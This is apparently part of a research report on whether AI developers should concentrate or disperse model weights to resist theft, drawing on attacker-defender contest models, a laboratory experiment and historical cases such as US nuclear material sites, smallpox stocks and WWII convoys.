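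Enders and Sandler (1993) tested whether terrorists switch between kinds of attack, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, this line of research found an immediate effect of about twelve fewer hijackings per quarter and four more hostage incidents of other kinds, rising to five in the longer run. An updated analysis found that incidents with deaths or injuries increased by 8.8 per quarter at first and 12.4 later. Hijackings before 2001 usually caused few casualties, so the replacement attacks may have done more harm than the hijackings the detectors prevented.

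Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) combined the available studies in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. On average, airport security was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. The overall effect was a fall of about 1, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0).

These averages rest on limited evidence. Lum and colleagues found, among more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, only seven evaluations of counterterrorism measures that met their standard. Several came from the same researchers and used similar data. Some counted attacks by month and others by quarter, and the team describes its pooled figures as illustrative. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database rates airport screening as "Promising" against hijackings, with the caveat that most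 of the data date from 1968 to 1988 and may not apply to today's airports.

The evidence on hardened official targets is mixed. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that fortifying US embassies led to more assassinations of diplomats outside the compounds. Lum and colleagues found that protecting embassies and diplomats had no clear overall effect. Incidents fell by an average of 0.45, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.2 to a rise of 1.3. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?* (2010), Brandt and Sandler found that as authorities became better at stopping attacks on officials and the military, terrorists turned to businesses and private individuals. They also found that terrorists' preferences and state sponsorship had changed over time, so hardening was not the only cause.

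Attacks also moved between regions after 2001. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, the share of transnational attacks in Europe and Central Asia fell from 37% in 1968–2001 to 13% in 2002–2016, while the share in the Middle East and North Africa rose from 17% to 35%. Tighter Western security may explain part of this, but many left-wing groups in Europe had also disappeared, and wars and instability had increased elsewhere.

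Other studies have found little displacement. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether security measures in the United States after September 11 had shifted attacks to American targets abroad. It found no support for this and concluded that the measures had influenced targets both inside and outside the country. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011) examined three counterterrorism measures and found that they worked, in most cases without displacement. Attackers may lack the skills or contacts for a different kind of operation, or may give up when their preferred one becomes too hard.

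None of these studies concerns data theft, but they suggest two ways displacement could occur with weights. A thief who wants a frontier model can move only to another holder of a comparable model, so displacement between developers depends on how similar their models are. The metal-detector studies mostly found a change of method, which can happen even with only one site. A developer that secures its software may face more attempts to bribe its staff, and putting all the weights in one building would not prevent that.

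## How attacker effort responds to the prize and the number of sites

Thieves who meet a stronger defence can go elsewhere, change their method, or try harder at the same site by hiring more hackers, offering larger bribes or persisting for longer. How hard they try depends on what they stand to gain, and a single site that holds everything may offer a larger prize than any of several smaller ones. A defender who consolidates therefore has to consider whether the stronger defence will outweigh any extra effort it attracts from attackers.

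### The attacker's best effort

Suppose a site is worth V to the attacker and the defender has spent d on it. Under the ratio form, an attacker who can see the defence chooses the effort a that maximises

Va/(a + d) − ca.

One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by Vd/(a + d)² and costs c. The attacker keeps adding effort until the two are equal, which happens at

a = √(Vd/c) − d.

The chance of success is then

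p = 1 − √(cd/V).

The attacker's effort reaches zero at d = V/c, where even the first unit of effort would gain no more than it costs. In the one-site example, with a prize of 4 and c = 1, a visible defence of 4 was therefore enough to deter an attack.

The table uses c = 1 and V = 100.

| Defence d | Attacker's effort a | Chance of success | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
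| 6.25 | 18.75 | 75% | 56.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 56.25 | 18.75 | 25% | 6.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As a site's defence d increases, the attacker's effort first rises and then falls. A small attack is enough against a barely defended site. More defence makes the attacker work harder until d reaches a quarter of V/c, where the attack succeeds half of the time. Beyond that, more defence gradually discourages the attacker.

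The attacker's response changes how much an extra unit of defence achieves. When the defence rises from 6.25 to 25, the attacker raises its effort from 18.75 to 25, and its chance of success falls from 75% to 50%. If the effort had stayed at 18.75, the chance would have fallen to 43%. When the defence rises from 25 to 56.25, the attacker reduces its effort, and its chance of success falls to 25%, compared with 31% if the effort had stayed at 25.

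Zhuang and Bier give a similar example in which each site has some inherent security before the defender spends anything. If V/c is below this inherent security, the attacker never attacks. If V/c is between one and four times the inherent security, any defensive spending reduces the attacker's effort. If V/c is higher still, the attacker's effort first rises with defensive spending and then falls. Zhuang and Bier compare the rise to escalation in the Cold War, and warn that a defender who ignores it will overestimate what its spending achieves.

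Complete deterrence also requires the attacker's first unit of effort to have a real cost. In a second version of the example, the attacker's cost grows with the square of its effort, so a very small attempt costs almost nothing. More defence then shrinks the attack towards zero but never eliminates it. This version may better fit a state that already employs hacking teams. If so, a strong defence would make the state's attempts smaller and less likely to succeed, but would not stop them.

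### Copies, shares and substitutes

Suppose the defender has a budget of 25, c = 1, and the total prize is 100. The defender can spend the budget on one vault or split it evenly over four sites.

| Arrangement | Prize at each site | Defence at each site | Chance that an attack on a site succeeds | Total spending that would deter every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vault | 100 | 25 | 0.50 | 100 |
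| Four sites, each with a full copy | 100 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 400 |
| Four sites, each with a quarter of the value | 25 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 100 |

If every site holds a full copy, each has a quarter of the vault's defence but offers the same prize, so an attack is more likely to succeed. If the sites divide the value, each has a quarter of the prize and a quarter of the defence. The attacker then puts a quarter of the effort into each site and has the same chance of success there as at the vault.

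Dividing the asset does not change the expected loss here, because the attacker finds all four sites worth attacking. It spends 6.25 on each, or 25 in total, and expects to take half of the value, as it would from the vault. An attacker who could mount only one operation would expect to take an eighth of it. The case for dividing an asset therefore depends largely on whether something limits the number of attacks.

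Zhuang and Bier show that the sites can be treated separately like this if their values add up, each side's cost per unit of effort is constant, and both sides are risk-neutral. If the cost per unit rises with total effort, effort spent on one target makes effort on the others more expensive. In one of their examples, a defender with a single target protects it against attack. When a second target appears that is worth thirty times as much to the attacker, the attacker ignores the first, and the defender protects the first only against natural disasters.

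With full copies, the attacker can do better than the 75% in the table by attacking all four sites at once. If it chooses its effort optimally, the chance that at least one of n sites falls is

1 − (cd/V)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾,

which is the earlier formula when n = 1. For four copies, this comes to 89%. The attacker spends about 4.6 on each site, or 18.5 in total, which is slightly less than it would spend on one site alone.

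Substitute models behave like copies here too, because the thief gets most of what it wants from the first theft. If four developers have close substitutes, a thief can get almost the whole prize by stealing from any one of them.

Models can also overlap only partly. Suppose each of four models is worth a given share of what the thief would gain from a merged site, the defender's loss is proportional to the thief's gain, and the thief attacks one site.

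| Value of one model, as a share of the merged prize | Chance that an attack on it succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.13L |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.32L |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.66L |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75L |

For the vault, the probability of theft is 0.50 and the expected loss is 0.50L. Theft is more likely at a separate site when one model is worth more than a quarter of the merged prize. But each theft from a separate site takes less, so separate sites have a higher expected loss only when one model is worth more than about 71% of the merged prize. Consolidation is therefore the better choice against a single attack only if the models are fairly close substitutes.

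### When consolidation lowers the chance of theft

The chance that an attack succeeds depends only on cd/V, where c is the attacker's cost per unit of effort, d is the defence at the site and V is the prize. If c stays the same, **consolidation lowers this chance when defence at the single site grows by a larger factor than the prize**. Merging four sites that each hold a full copy of the weights, along with their budgets, multiplies the defence by four and leaves the prize unchanged, so the chance falls. If each site instead holds a different quarter of the weights, merging multiplies both by four and the chance stays the same.

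The rule holds beyond the ratio form, for any formula in which the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, including the version with a power μ. If the prize and the defence both double, an attacker who doubles its effort has the same chance of success, and its expected gain and costs both double. This is true at every level of effort, so the attacker's best effort also doubles.

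The merged owner's spending determines whether the defence grows enough. If four owners of substitute models each spend 25 before merging and the merged owner spends 50, the chance that an attack on one site succeeds falls from 50% to 29%. If the merged owner spends only 25, the chance stays at 50%, and merging helps only by leaving the attacker fewer sites to try.

Merging projects may also increase the prize, because a merged project could combine its members' best ideas and computing power to produce a more valuable model than any of them had. The research organisation Forethought has argued that a single project would invite stronger attacks. In the example with a shared budget of 25, the prize at the vault would have to grow from 100 to 400 before the vault was as easy to rob as one of the four sites with full copies. A fall in the attacker's cost to a quarter of its original level would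 have the same effect.

The rule fails when success depends on the difference between the two efforts. Under the difference form with k = 0.25, an attacker exceeds the defender's effort by 12.5 and succeeds 96% of the time, whether it faces the vault's defence of 25 or a full copy's defence of 6.25. Strengthening the vault increases the effort theft requires but doesn't make theft less likely until the defence reaches about 83, when the attacker no longer gains from attacking. Dividing the value into quarters lowers the chance of success to 80%, because each quarter justifies less effort. Under this formula, consolidating full copies helps against a single attack only if it brings deterrence within the defender's budget. Deterrence would take a total defence of 83 with one site and 333 with four.

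So far the budget has been fixed. If the defender instead chooses its budget, and each unit costs 1, then under the ratio form it should deter the attack completely if its loss L is at least 2V/c. If there are n full copies and the attacker can strike them all, complete deterrence is worthwhile only if L is at least (n + 1)V/c.

Suppose c = 1, V = 100 and L = 300. With one site, the defender spends 100 and nobody attacks. With four copies, deterrence would cost 400, which is more than the loss it would prevent. The defender does best by spending about 8 on each site, or about 32 in total, and accepting an 87% chance of theft. The total cost, including the expected loss, is 292.

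### Contests in which the defender must hold every front

A similar collapse occurs when the two sides move simultaneously. Clark and Konrad study a conflict with many fronts, each a separate contest under the ratio form. They find that with many fronts the defender's expected payoff is zero, even if the defender has an advantage at each one, and that the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

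Let L be the value to the defender of holding every front, and let each unit of effort cost either side 1. As long as L is at least (n − 1)V, both sides spread their effort evenly across the fronts, and the attacker wins each one with probability V/(V + L). The defender has to win all n, so it succeeds with probability (L/(V + L))ⁿ. Each new front lowers that probability and raises the defender's total spending. When L = (n − 1)V, the defender's expected benefit equals its spending.

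With more fronts than that, the defender gives up with probability 1 − L/((n − 1)V) and otherwise defends all of them. With ten fronts, V = 40 and L = 200, it gives up 44% of the time. The defender makes a serious effort everywhere or none at all, because a weak defence would cost money and probably fail somewhere. It cannot always give up, because an attacker who expected no resistance would spend almost nothing, and a modest defence would then be worthwhile.

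Kovenock and Roberson analyse the same conflict without luck, so the side that commits more force to a target wins there. Each side has to be unpredictable, because an opponent who knew the amount could win by committing slightly more. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random, with a random amount of force, and the defender covers either all the targets or none. The defender's expected payoff is L − nV, or zero if that is negative.

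The table compares the two models for V = 40 and L = 200.

| Fronts | With luck: chance that all hold | With luck: defender's payoff | Without luck: chance that all hold | Without luck: defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 139 | 90% | 160 |
| 2 | 69% | 93 | 80% | 120 |
| 4 | 48% | 32 | 60% | 40 |
| 5 | 40% | 13 | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 33% | 0 | 42% | 0 |

In all the models, each additional front hurts the defender, and a defender who values success five times as much as the attacker does gains nothing from the contest once there are six fronts. The attacker strikes every front in models where luck affects the outcome, but only one in models where it doesn't.

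### Why luck changes the attack

Spreading a fixed amount of effort over more sites helps the attacker under the ratio form, but it can make every attack fail if the larger force always wins. Suppose each of four sites has a defence of 6.25 and the attacker has 18.75 units of effort. Under the ratio form, attacking one site with everything succeeds 75% of the time, while dividing the effort evenly among all four gives an 89% chance of at least one success. Dividing it helps because each attempt has its own chance of success and the first units of effort at a site are the most productive. If the larger force always wins, an even split fails everywhere because it puts only about 4.7 units against 6.25 at each site, while concentrating all 18.75 on one site is certain to succeed.

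A defender can make attacking a single target even more attractive by randomising. In one equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct, the defender randomly picks one level of defence and applies it to every target. The attacker then wins somewhere only if its largest force exceeds that level, so any smaller force sent elsewhere is wasted.

The model without luck is also somewhat relevant when luck has some effect on outcomes. In a single contest with constant unit costs, it gives the same equilibrium payoffs as the model with luck whenever the power μ is above 2. Kovenock and Roberson therefore treat it as a benchmark for that range.

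Stealing weights probably depends a good deal on luck, because an attacker cannot know in advance whether an employee will open a malicious file or whether a particular server has a flaw. This favours trying every holder of comparable weights, provided that luck at one holder is independent of luck at the others, as Clark and Konrad's model assumes. Additional attempts are worth less if the developers share the same software.

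Kovenock and Roberson also model groups of targets in which the attacker must win every target. A group of n such targets counts as 1/n of a target in the formula for the defender's payoff. For V = 40 and L = 200, the defender's expected payoff is 80 with three full copies, 160 with one vault and 187 with a secret split into three pieces that a thief must combine. To steal the split secret, an attacker has to attack all three sites, while the defender can guard just one, chosen at random. As with any split key, this advantage ends once a machine combines the pieces.

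### A laboratory test

Kovenock, Roberson and the economist Roman Sheremeta tested both predictions in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, using 96 Purdue University undergraduates over eight sessions. In each round, an attacker and a defender secretly divided tokens among four targets. The defender won 200 tokens if every target held, and the attacker won a prize of 40 or 80 if any target fell. Both sides lost whatever they spent.

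Half of the sessions used the ratio form, which is a lottery at each target, and half gave each target to the higher spender. Every participant played 20 rounds with each prize, changing roles halfway through and facing a random opponent in each round. Participants received a fixed fee of $20 plus their earnings from four randomly selected rounds, for an average total of $25.

| Contest and attacker's prize | Attacker's chance of winning (predicted, observed) | Attacker struck at most one target | Attacker struck all four | Defender covered all four |
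|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52%, 51% | 54% | 24% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74%, 68% | 51% | 32% | 84% |
| Higher spender wins, 40 | 40%, 33% | 89% | 6% | 87% |
| Higher spender wins, 80 | 69%, 68% | 81% | 12% | 62% |

As expected, attackers spent more and won more often when the prize doubled. Their average spending rose by about three quarters in both kinds of contest. Defenders also gave up more often. In contests where the higher spender wins, defenders left every target undefended in 30% of rounds when the prize was 80, close to the 38% that the theory predicts.

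The number of targets that attackers struck matched the theory only when luck played no part in the outcome. In the lottery, the theory predicted that they would always attack all four targets, but more than half of the time they attacked only one or none. The researchers suggest that people find it natural to aim at one target when one success is enough.

Striking only one target may have reduced the students' earnings. In the lottery, among attackers who spent no more than twice the predicted amount, those who struck all four targets had expected earnings of 6.7 tokens per round with the low prize, compared with 3.8 for those who struck one. With the high prize, the figures were 29.5 and 23.4. The difference almost disappeared when all attackers were included, because many of those who struck all four had spent far too much. An experienced attacker that controlled its spending would have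 more reason to spread its attempts than the students' behaviour suggests.

Participants also spent more than predicted overall, by an average of 21% to 47% in the lottery, which is common in such experiments. A defender who relies on the effort formula may therefore underestimate the attack. The experiment always used four targets, so it supports the predictions about the size of the prize but does not test what happens when a defender consolidates. The participants were also students investing tokens for 80 minutes, and their behavior is a weak guide to that of intelligence agencies planning operations over years.

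In the model without luck, attackers may strike one target or none because that is their best strategy. The researchers suggest this could explain why periods of intense terrorism are rare, which is commonly attributed to terrorists lacking the resources to attack constantly. Likewise, if a developer sees few attempts on its weights, that does not show that attackers are weak.

### Networks with one defended centre

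Network models also consider how sites should connect to each other. *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) studies which nodes are key to defend. In the earlier *Network Design and Defence* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2012), the defender also designs the network, paying for each link and each protected node. An attacker then removes up to k unprotected nodes, and the defender wants the remaining nodes to stay connected.

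If a protected node cannot be removed and the network is worth building, only two designs can be best. One is a star, in which a single protected centre links to every other node. The other has no protected nodes but has enough links to stay connected after an attacker removes any k nodes. With six nodes and k = 2, the star needs five links and one protected node, while the unprotected design needs nine links. The star is cheaper if protecting a node costs less than four links.

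Imperfect protection weakens the case for a single centre. If an attack on a protected node succeeds 10% of the time, the star stays connected with probability 90%. A network with two protected hubs, each linked to all four of the other nodes, stays connected with probability 99%, because the attacker must remove both hubs. It needs three more links and one more protected node than the star. Dziubiński and Goyal find that such designs can be best when protection is unreliable.

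In *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*, Goyal and Vigier (2014) model attacks that spread from captured nodes to their neighbours, like a computer worm. At each protected node, attacking and defending resources fight, and the loser's are destroyed while the winner's survive. They find that the best design is often a star network with all defences at the centre, although several hubs are better under some conditions.

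*Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) compares a star network, which has one hub, with a network that has two. The network is large, and the attacker and defender have equal resources. In the star, they fight once, at the centre, and each wins half of the time. With two hubs, the defender splits its resources and the attacker can strike both. Both hubs survive a quarter of the time, and both fall a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, one hub falls, and the attacker then moves from it to the other hub and wins there half of the time.

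The whole network therefore falls half the time under either design. The star survives intact the other half of the time, while the two-hub network survives intact a quarter of the time and keeps half its nodes in the remaining quarter. If a network's value grows with the square of the number of connected nodes, the star preserves 50% of its value on average and the two-hub network preserves 31%.

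These models measure success by how much of the network survives, so they describe sabotage better than theft. Unreliable protection is a reason to add a second hub only if the threat is destruction, because a second copy of the weights makes theft easier.

A developer can still use the star's layout against theft. It can run the model at one defended centre and let customers send questions and receive answers over the internet. The customers' computers are then outer nodes that hold no weights, and a thief who breaks into one still has to get into the centre.

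## Past decisions to concentrate protected assets

The star network keeps everything of value at one defended centre. Governments have made similar choices about nuclear material, smallpox virus and merchant ships. They encountered problems that the models mostly leave out, such as guards who ignore alarms and owners who lose track of what they hold.

### Nuclear material in the United States

In 2007, the US Department of Energy kept material for nuclear weapons at ten sites in eight states and planned to reduce the number of sites to five, according to *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The plan mainly concerned Category I material, which includes finished weapons as well as plutonium and highly enriched uranium in quantities and forms that could produce a nuclear explosion.

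Losses here fall between the weakest-link and additive structures. Enough material for one bomb, stolen from any site, could cause a catastrophe, and each further bomb would make it worse. Unlike someone who copies a file, the thief has to carry the material away, so the owner can discover the theft by checking its stock. Small amounts are also less dangerous, because if every site held less than a Category I quantity, a thief would have to rob several of them to build a bomb, much as a thief would need several parts of a split encryption key to use it. But the department held hundreds of tons, far too much to divide into such small amounts.

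The main aim was to save money. The department expected to spend $464 million securing and storing the material at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California from 2007 to 2014. Storing plutonium at the Hanford Site in Washington State would cost over $800 million through 2018. In *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012*, Plaue (2012), a federal safety board's representative, also gives lower security costs as the main reason for removing the material from Livermore.

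Progress was slow. GAO found that after nearly two years the responsible committee had drafted only two of eight plans, partly because it had lacked data on how much each site held and was unsure who had to approve its plans. Sandia National Laboratory finished removing its most sensitive material in early 2008, and Livermore finished in September 2012. *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Riley, 2013) describes five years of work on about 1,700 items, almost all of which staff had to process before shipping.

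Livermore also had to retain its guards until the material was removed, so it offered each of them $50,000 to stay, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012). The bonuses totaled about $15.2 million, or about half the expected annual saving of $30 million. ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014) put the potential saving at about $40 million a year.

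The department did not get down to five sites on schedule. Earlier plans called for clearing Los Alamos by 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008). But Livermore sent some of its material to Los Alamos and arranged for its staff to work there, so at least six sites were still in use in 2013.

Clearing Livermore removed a poorly guarded store, where a later GAO report counted 54 security deficiencies. Whether the material became safer depended on how well the receiving site was guarded. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a Nevada facility that failed a mock terrorist attack. POGO blames officials for not increasing security there before material arrived from Los Alamos.

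### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 in Tennessee was one of the five sites meant to keep Category I material, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on July 28 of that year, three anti-nuclear protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores most of the country's highly enriched uranium. According to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, they sang and chanted for 20 minutes before a single guard arrived.

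The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how many defences failed at once. Alarms sounded, but the guards were used to false ones. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. A movable camera showed the intruders, but the officer using it didn't notice them. Other officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers. The site also lacked an extra barrier included in its original plans, and some officials attributed the omission to cost.

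In the exponential form, defence works like a series of independent layers, but at Y-12 the layers weakened each other. False alarms may have made the guards complacent, and broken cameras made real alarms harder to check. Separate contractors ran the equipment and supplied the guards, which made the two harder to manage together.

The models also assume that a defender who closes some sites can spend the savings on the others. At Y-12, the guard contractor had cut patrols after the government told it to plan for a smaller security budget. Headquarters officials attributed the reductions mainly to changes in the site's footprint and to new technology.

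The managers also did not know how weak the site was. Their quarterly reports relied on the contractors' own assessments, and a federal review two months earlier had indicated that the alarm system was highly likely to detect intruders. The inspection after the break-in also had problems because the guards' knowledge test had leaked along with its answers, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

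The protesters never entered the building and took nothing. The break-in is evidence that spending is a poor measure of defence, but not that a thief could have stolen the uranium. Thefts of enough material for a bomb are also too rare for anyone to compare the risk of theft before and after consolidation.

### Smallpox virus

Smallpox virus is a closer match to model weights because anyone with one vial can grow more, so a thief could take a small sample and leave the rest. Theft or accidental release from any laboratory could start an outbreak, so the laboratories form a weakest-link system. Destroying one laboratory's stock would do little harm beyond interrupting research.

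As vaccination campaigns were eliminating smallpox, the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote to governments and 823 laboratories to find out who still had the virus. Fenner and colleagues (1988) count 75 laboratories with stocks in 1975 in *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of a history of the eradication campaign. WHO asked laboratories that did not need the virus to destroy it or send it to an approved centre, and by July 1977 only 18 still held it.

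In August 1978, ten months after the last known natural case of smallpox, an outbreak linked to a laboratory began in Birmingham, England. The publicity changed several laboratory directors' minds about keeping the virus. Five of the eight European laboratories that still had it gave it up by the end of 1979, leaving seven in the world. WHO kept up the pressure, and by the end of 1983 only two remained, at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow. A later WHO report lists the Russian repository at VECTOR, a research centre in the Novosibirsk region, and describes inspections of both repositories every two years.

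If each laboratory had an independent 0.5% chance a year of letting the virus escape, the chance of at least one escape would be 31% a year with 75 laboratories, 9% with 18 and 1% with two. The 0.5% figure is not absurdly high, since Britain alone had two incidents between 1973 and 1978. Closing laboratories therefore reduces the risk even if the remaining ones spend nothing more on safety.

The remaining laboratories also became safer. In 1969, WHO recommended little more than a separate room entered through a vestibule. By the end of the 1970s, it recommended airlocks, filtered air, showers and sterilised waste. Each of the two final centres built a new high-security laboratory, which took more than three years to build and test. Such fixed costs are hard to justify at 75 sites.

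Laboratories had little reason to resist giving up their smallpox virus. Once the disease was gone, few needed samples for diagnosis, and scientists could study cloned fragments of the virus's DNA instead. An escape was also becoming more dangerous to everyone else, because countries had stopped routine vaccination and immunity was fading. The potential harm from stolen virus has grown with time, unlike the value of stolen AI weights, which usually falls as rivals catch up.

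WHO's count of smallpox virus stocks was never complete. Staff at several laboratories discovered stocks after declaring in good faith that they had none. In 1979, forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. Fenner and colleagues warn that freezers that nobody has fully cleaned out may hold more vials, which are unprotected because the current staff don't know about them.

In a weakest-link model, one repository is safer than two, and none is safer still. In 1986 a WHO committee recommended that the two centres holding smallpox virus destroy their stocks in 1987, but both still have them. Destroying the stocks might not eliminate the virus permanently, since Fenner and colleagues thought that scientists could, with considerable effort, rebuild it from cloned fragments of its DNA.

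The laboratory incidents were accidents, whereas a thief can look for the weakest site and try harder when the defences improve. The case therefore supports reducing the number of holders, but it provides little evidence about how well two sites would withstand a determined thief, and none that owners would give up something they still considered valuable.

### Merchant convoys

During the Second World War, German submarines tried to sink the merchant ships that supplied Britain. Each ship was a separate asset, and the total loss was the sum of the individual losses, so the models suggest that dispersal might be safer. A convoy of dozens of ships also seems to give the attacker a much larger target.

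Yet ships in convoy were safer. In early 1942, ships in American-controlled waters had a monthly loss rate of 20% if they sailed alone and 4% in convoy. Sternhell and Thorndike (1946), in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, part of a US Navy study, explain the difference in three steps:

- **Contact.** A submarine can detect a large convoy from farther away than a single ship, but not in proportion to its size. They estimate that the distance grows with the cube root of the number of ships. A submarine can therefore detect a 30-ship convoy from about three times as far, but there is only one convoy to find instead of 30 ships. Submarines make about a tenth as many contacts.
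- **Approach.** Escorts make a submarine about half as likely to reach a firing position.
- **Attack.** A salvo of torpedoes sinks about twice as many ships in a convoy, because one that misses its target may hit another.

Multiplying the three factors gives a tenth of the losses. The observed ratio was a fifth, perhaps because U-boats that found a convoy called in others. Sternhell and Thorndike calculate that if ten U-boats attacked effectively on every contact, sailing in convoy would no longer have an advantage.

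### Blackett's analysis of convoy size

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed operational research for the Royal Navy, helped settle how large a convoy should be, according to Weapons and Warfare, a history website that quotes him at length. The Admiralty thought large convoys were more dangerous, so it preferred about 40 ships and allowed no more than 60. Over the previous two years, convoys smaller than 40, with an average of 32 ships, had lost 2.5% of their ships, while larger convoys, with an average of 54, had lost 1.1%. That is about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one.

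According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, Blackett first found the pattern in the statistics, and another analyst later explained it. A convoy's size hardly affected the chance that a U-boat would sight it. The U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Once inside, it sank the same number of ships in a large convoy as in a small one, because it always had more targets than it could attack.

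Escorts guard the perimeter of a convoy, while merchant ships fill its area, so a convoy with three times as many ships has a perimeter only √3, or about 1.7, times as long. The Admiralty's rule gave a convoy of N ships 3 + N/10 escorts, so three convoys of 20 had five each and one convoy of 60 had nine. Nine escorts around the large convoy are about as close together as five around a small one. An attack should therefore sink the same number of ships in either case, but the percentage lost is a third as high in the large convoy. Merging the three convoys also frees six escorts. If they stay with the large convoy, its escorts are 1.7 times as dense as those around a small one.

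The Admiralty issued new orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

American data support the same conclusion. Sternhell and Thorndike examined 114 transatlantic convoys from July 1942 to March 1943. On average, about one ship was sunk per convoy, whether the convoy had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69. Both groups had between six and seven escorts, so each ship was safer in a large convoy even without additional escorts.

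Sternhell and Thorndike compared the effects of convoy size and shared protection by considering a case in which ten merchant ships, one escort and 12 hours of air patrols were available each day. The Navy could send the merchant ships in convoys of 30, 60 or 90. The table shows each ship's estimated risk relative to its risk in a 30-ship convoy.

| Source of the change in risk | 30 ships | 60 ships | 90 ships |
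|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy size, including fewer contacts | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| More escort ships per convoy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| More hours of air cover per convoy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All three combined | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

These figures are rough estimates, not observed losses. They suggest that forming convoys helped mainly by reducing contacts, while making convoys larger helped mainly by letting more ships share escorts and aircraft.

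In recorded attacks by groups of U-boats in 1941 and 1942, each U-boat sank an average of 0.88 ships when a convoy had about three escorts, 0.75 when it had about seven and 0.34 when it had about eleven. This suggests that the later escorts reduced sinkings more than the earlier ones, so the defence curve may not show the diminishing returns usually assumed. The comparison is imperfect because the Allies tended to send more escorts where the danger was greatest.

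### Why convoys differ from vaults

A thief who breaks into a vault can take everything in it, but a U-boat that reached a convoy could usually sink only one or two ships before it had to withdraw. Adding ships therefore reduced the share that one attack could destroy. The limit on sinkings mattered less in small convoys. In the data, American submarines sank 0.23 ships per lone Japanese ship they attacked or encountered and 1.07 per ten-ship convoy, so larger convoys lost more ships in total, although each ship's risk fell.

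Germany responded to convoys by gathering U-boats into "wolf packs", much as the attacker in the effort models tries harder when the prize is larger. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines another response, which Royal Navy analysts feared but Germany never adopted. U-boats would stay about 8,000 yards from the centre of the convoy and fire at the whole mass, instead of slipping past the escorts to attack individual ships. In a simulation of one battle, this tactic sank 1.81 ships per U-boat, compared with 1.07 in the real battle. The number sunk per torpedo was about the same, so the gain came mainly from firing more torpedoes.

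Lloyd and colleagues argue that this tactic would have favored smaller convoys, but their geometry supports a weaker conclusion. If a convoy is four times as large, each torpedo is twice as likely to hit a ship. The same salvo would then hit twice as many ships, but each ship's risk would be halved because there are four times as many of them. Ships in the large convoy would be at greater risk only if it attracted more than twice as many torpedoes.

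Convoys also slowed shipping, because ships waited in port for others and then sailed at the speed of the group. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated that on American coastal routes in June 1943, ships in convoy carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried alone. With the loss rates of 4% in convoy and 20% alone, convoys would deliver more in total only if the war lasted more than about seven months.

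The convoy data come from wartime operations in which weather, routes and air cover also varied, so they cannot isolate the effect of convoy size as an experiment could. They also do not cover theft by copying.

### Concealment and detection

Convoys were safer partly because they were hard to find in the ocean. Whether concealment favours concentration depends on how much the attacker can take from each place it finds. Suppose that attackers sink every lone ship they find. A 30-ship convoy is found about a tenth as often as 30 lone ships are in total, so it is safer only if it loses fewer than about ten ships each time. If attackers could destroy the whole convoy whenever they found it, the ships would be safer sailing separately.

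Fewer groups were also easier to steer away from known U-boats, but steering them required radio messages that the enemy might read. *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications*, a US Navy study, estimates that messages decrypted in time to be useful doubled the rate at which U-boats found convoys. One intelligence leak can therefore undo much of the benefit of concealment.

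Fixed sites gain less from concentration. The location of Y-12 is public, and clearing Livermore did not make the remaining sites harder to find. Hiding full copies of an asset in many places instead protects it well against destruction but poorly against theft, because a thief has to find only one copy. The forgotten smallpox vials carried this risk of theft and were not useful as a backup.

### What the cases imply for the models

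| Case | Assumption it supports | Assumption it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Each site has large fixed costs, so closing sites saves money | The savings strengthen the remaining sites, and layers of defence fail independently |
| Smallpox virus | When one sample is enough, each additional holder adds risk | The defender knows where every copy is |
| Merchant convoys | Shared defence can protect a large group better, and a larger prize attracts a larger attack | A successful attack takes everything at the site, and extra defence has diminishing returns |

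## How frontier weights fit the assumptions

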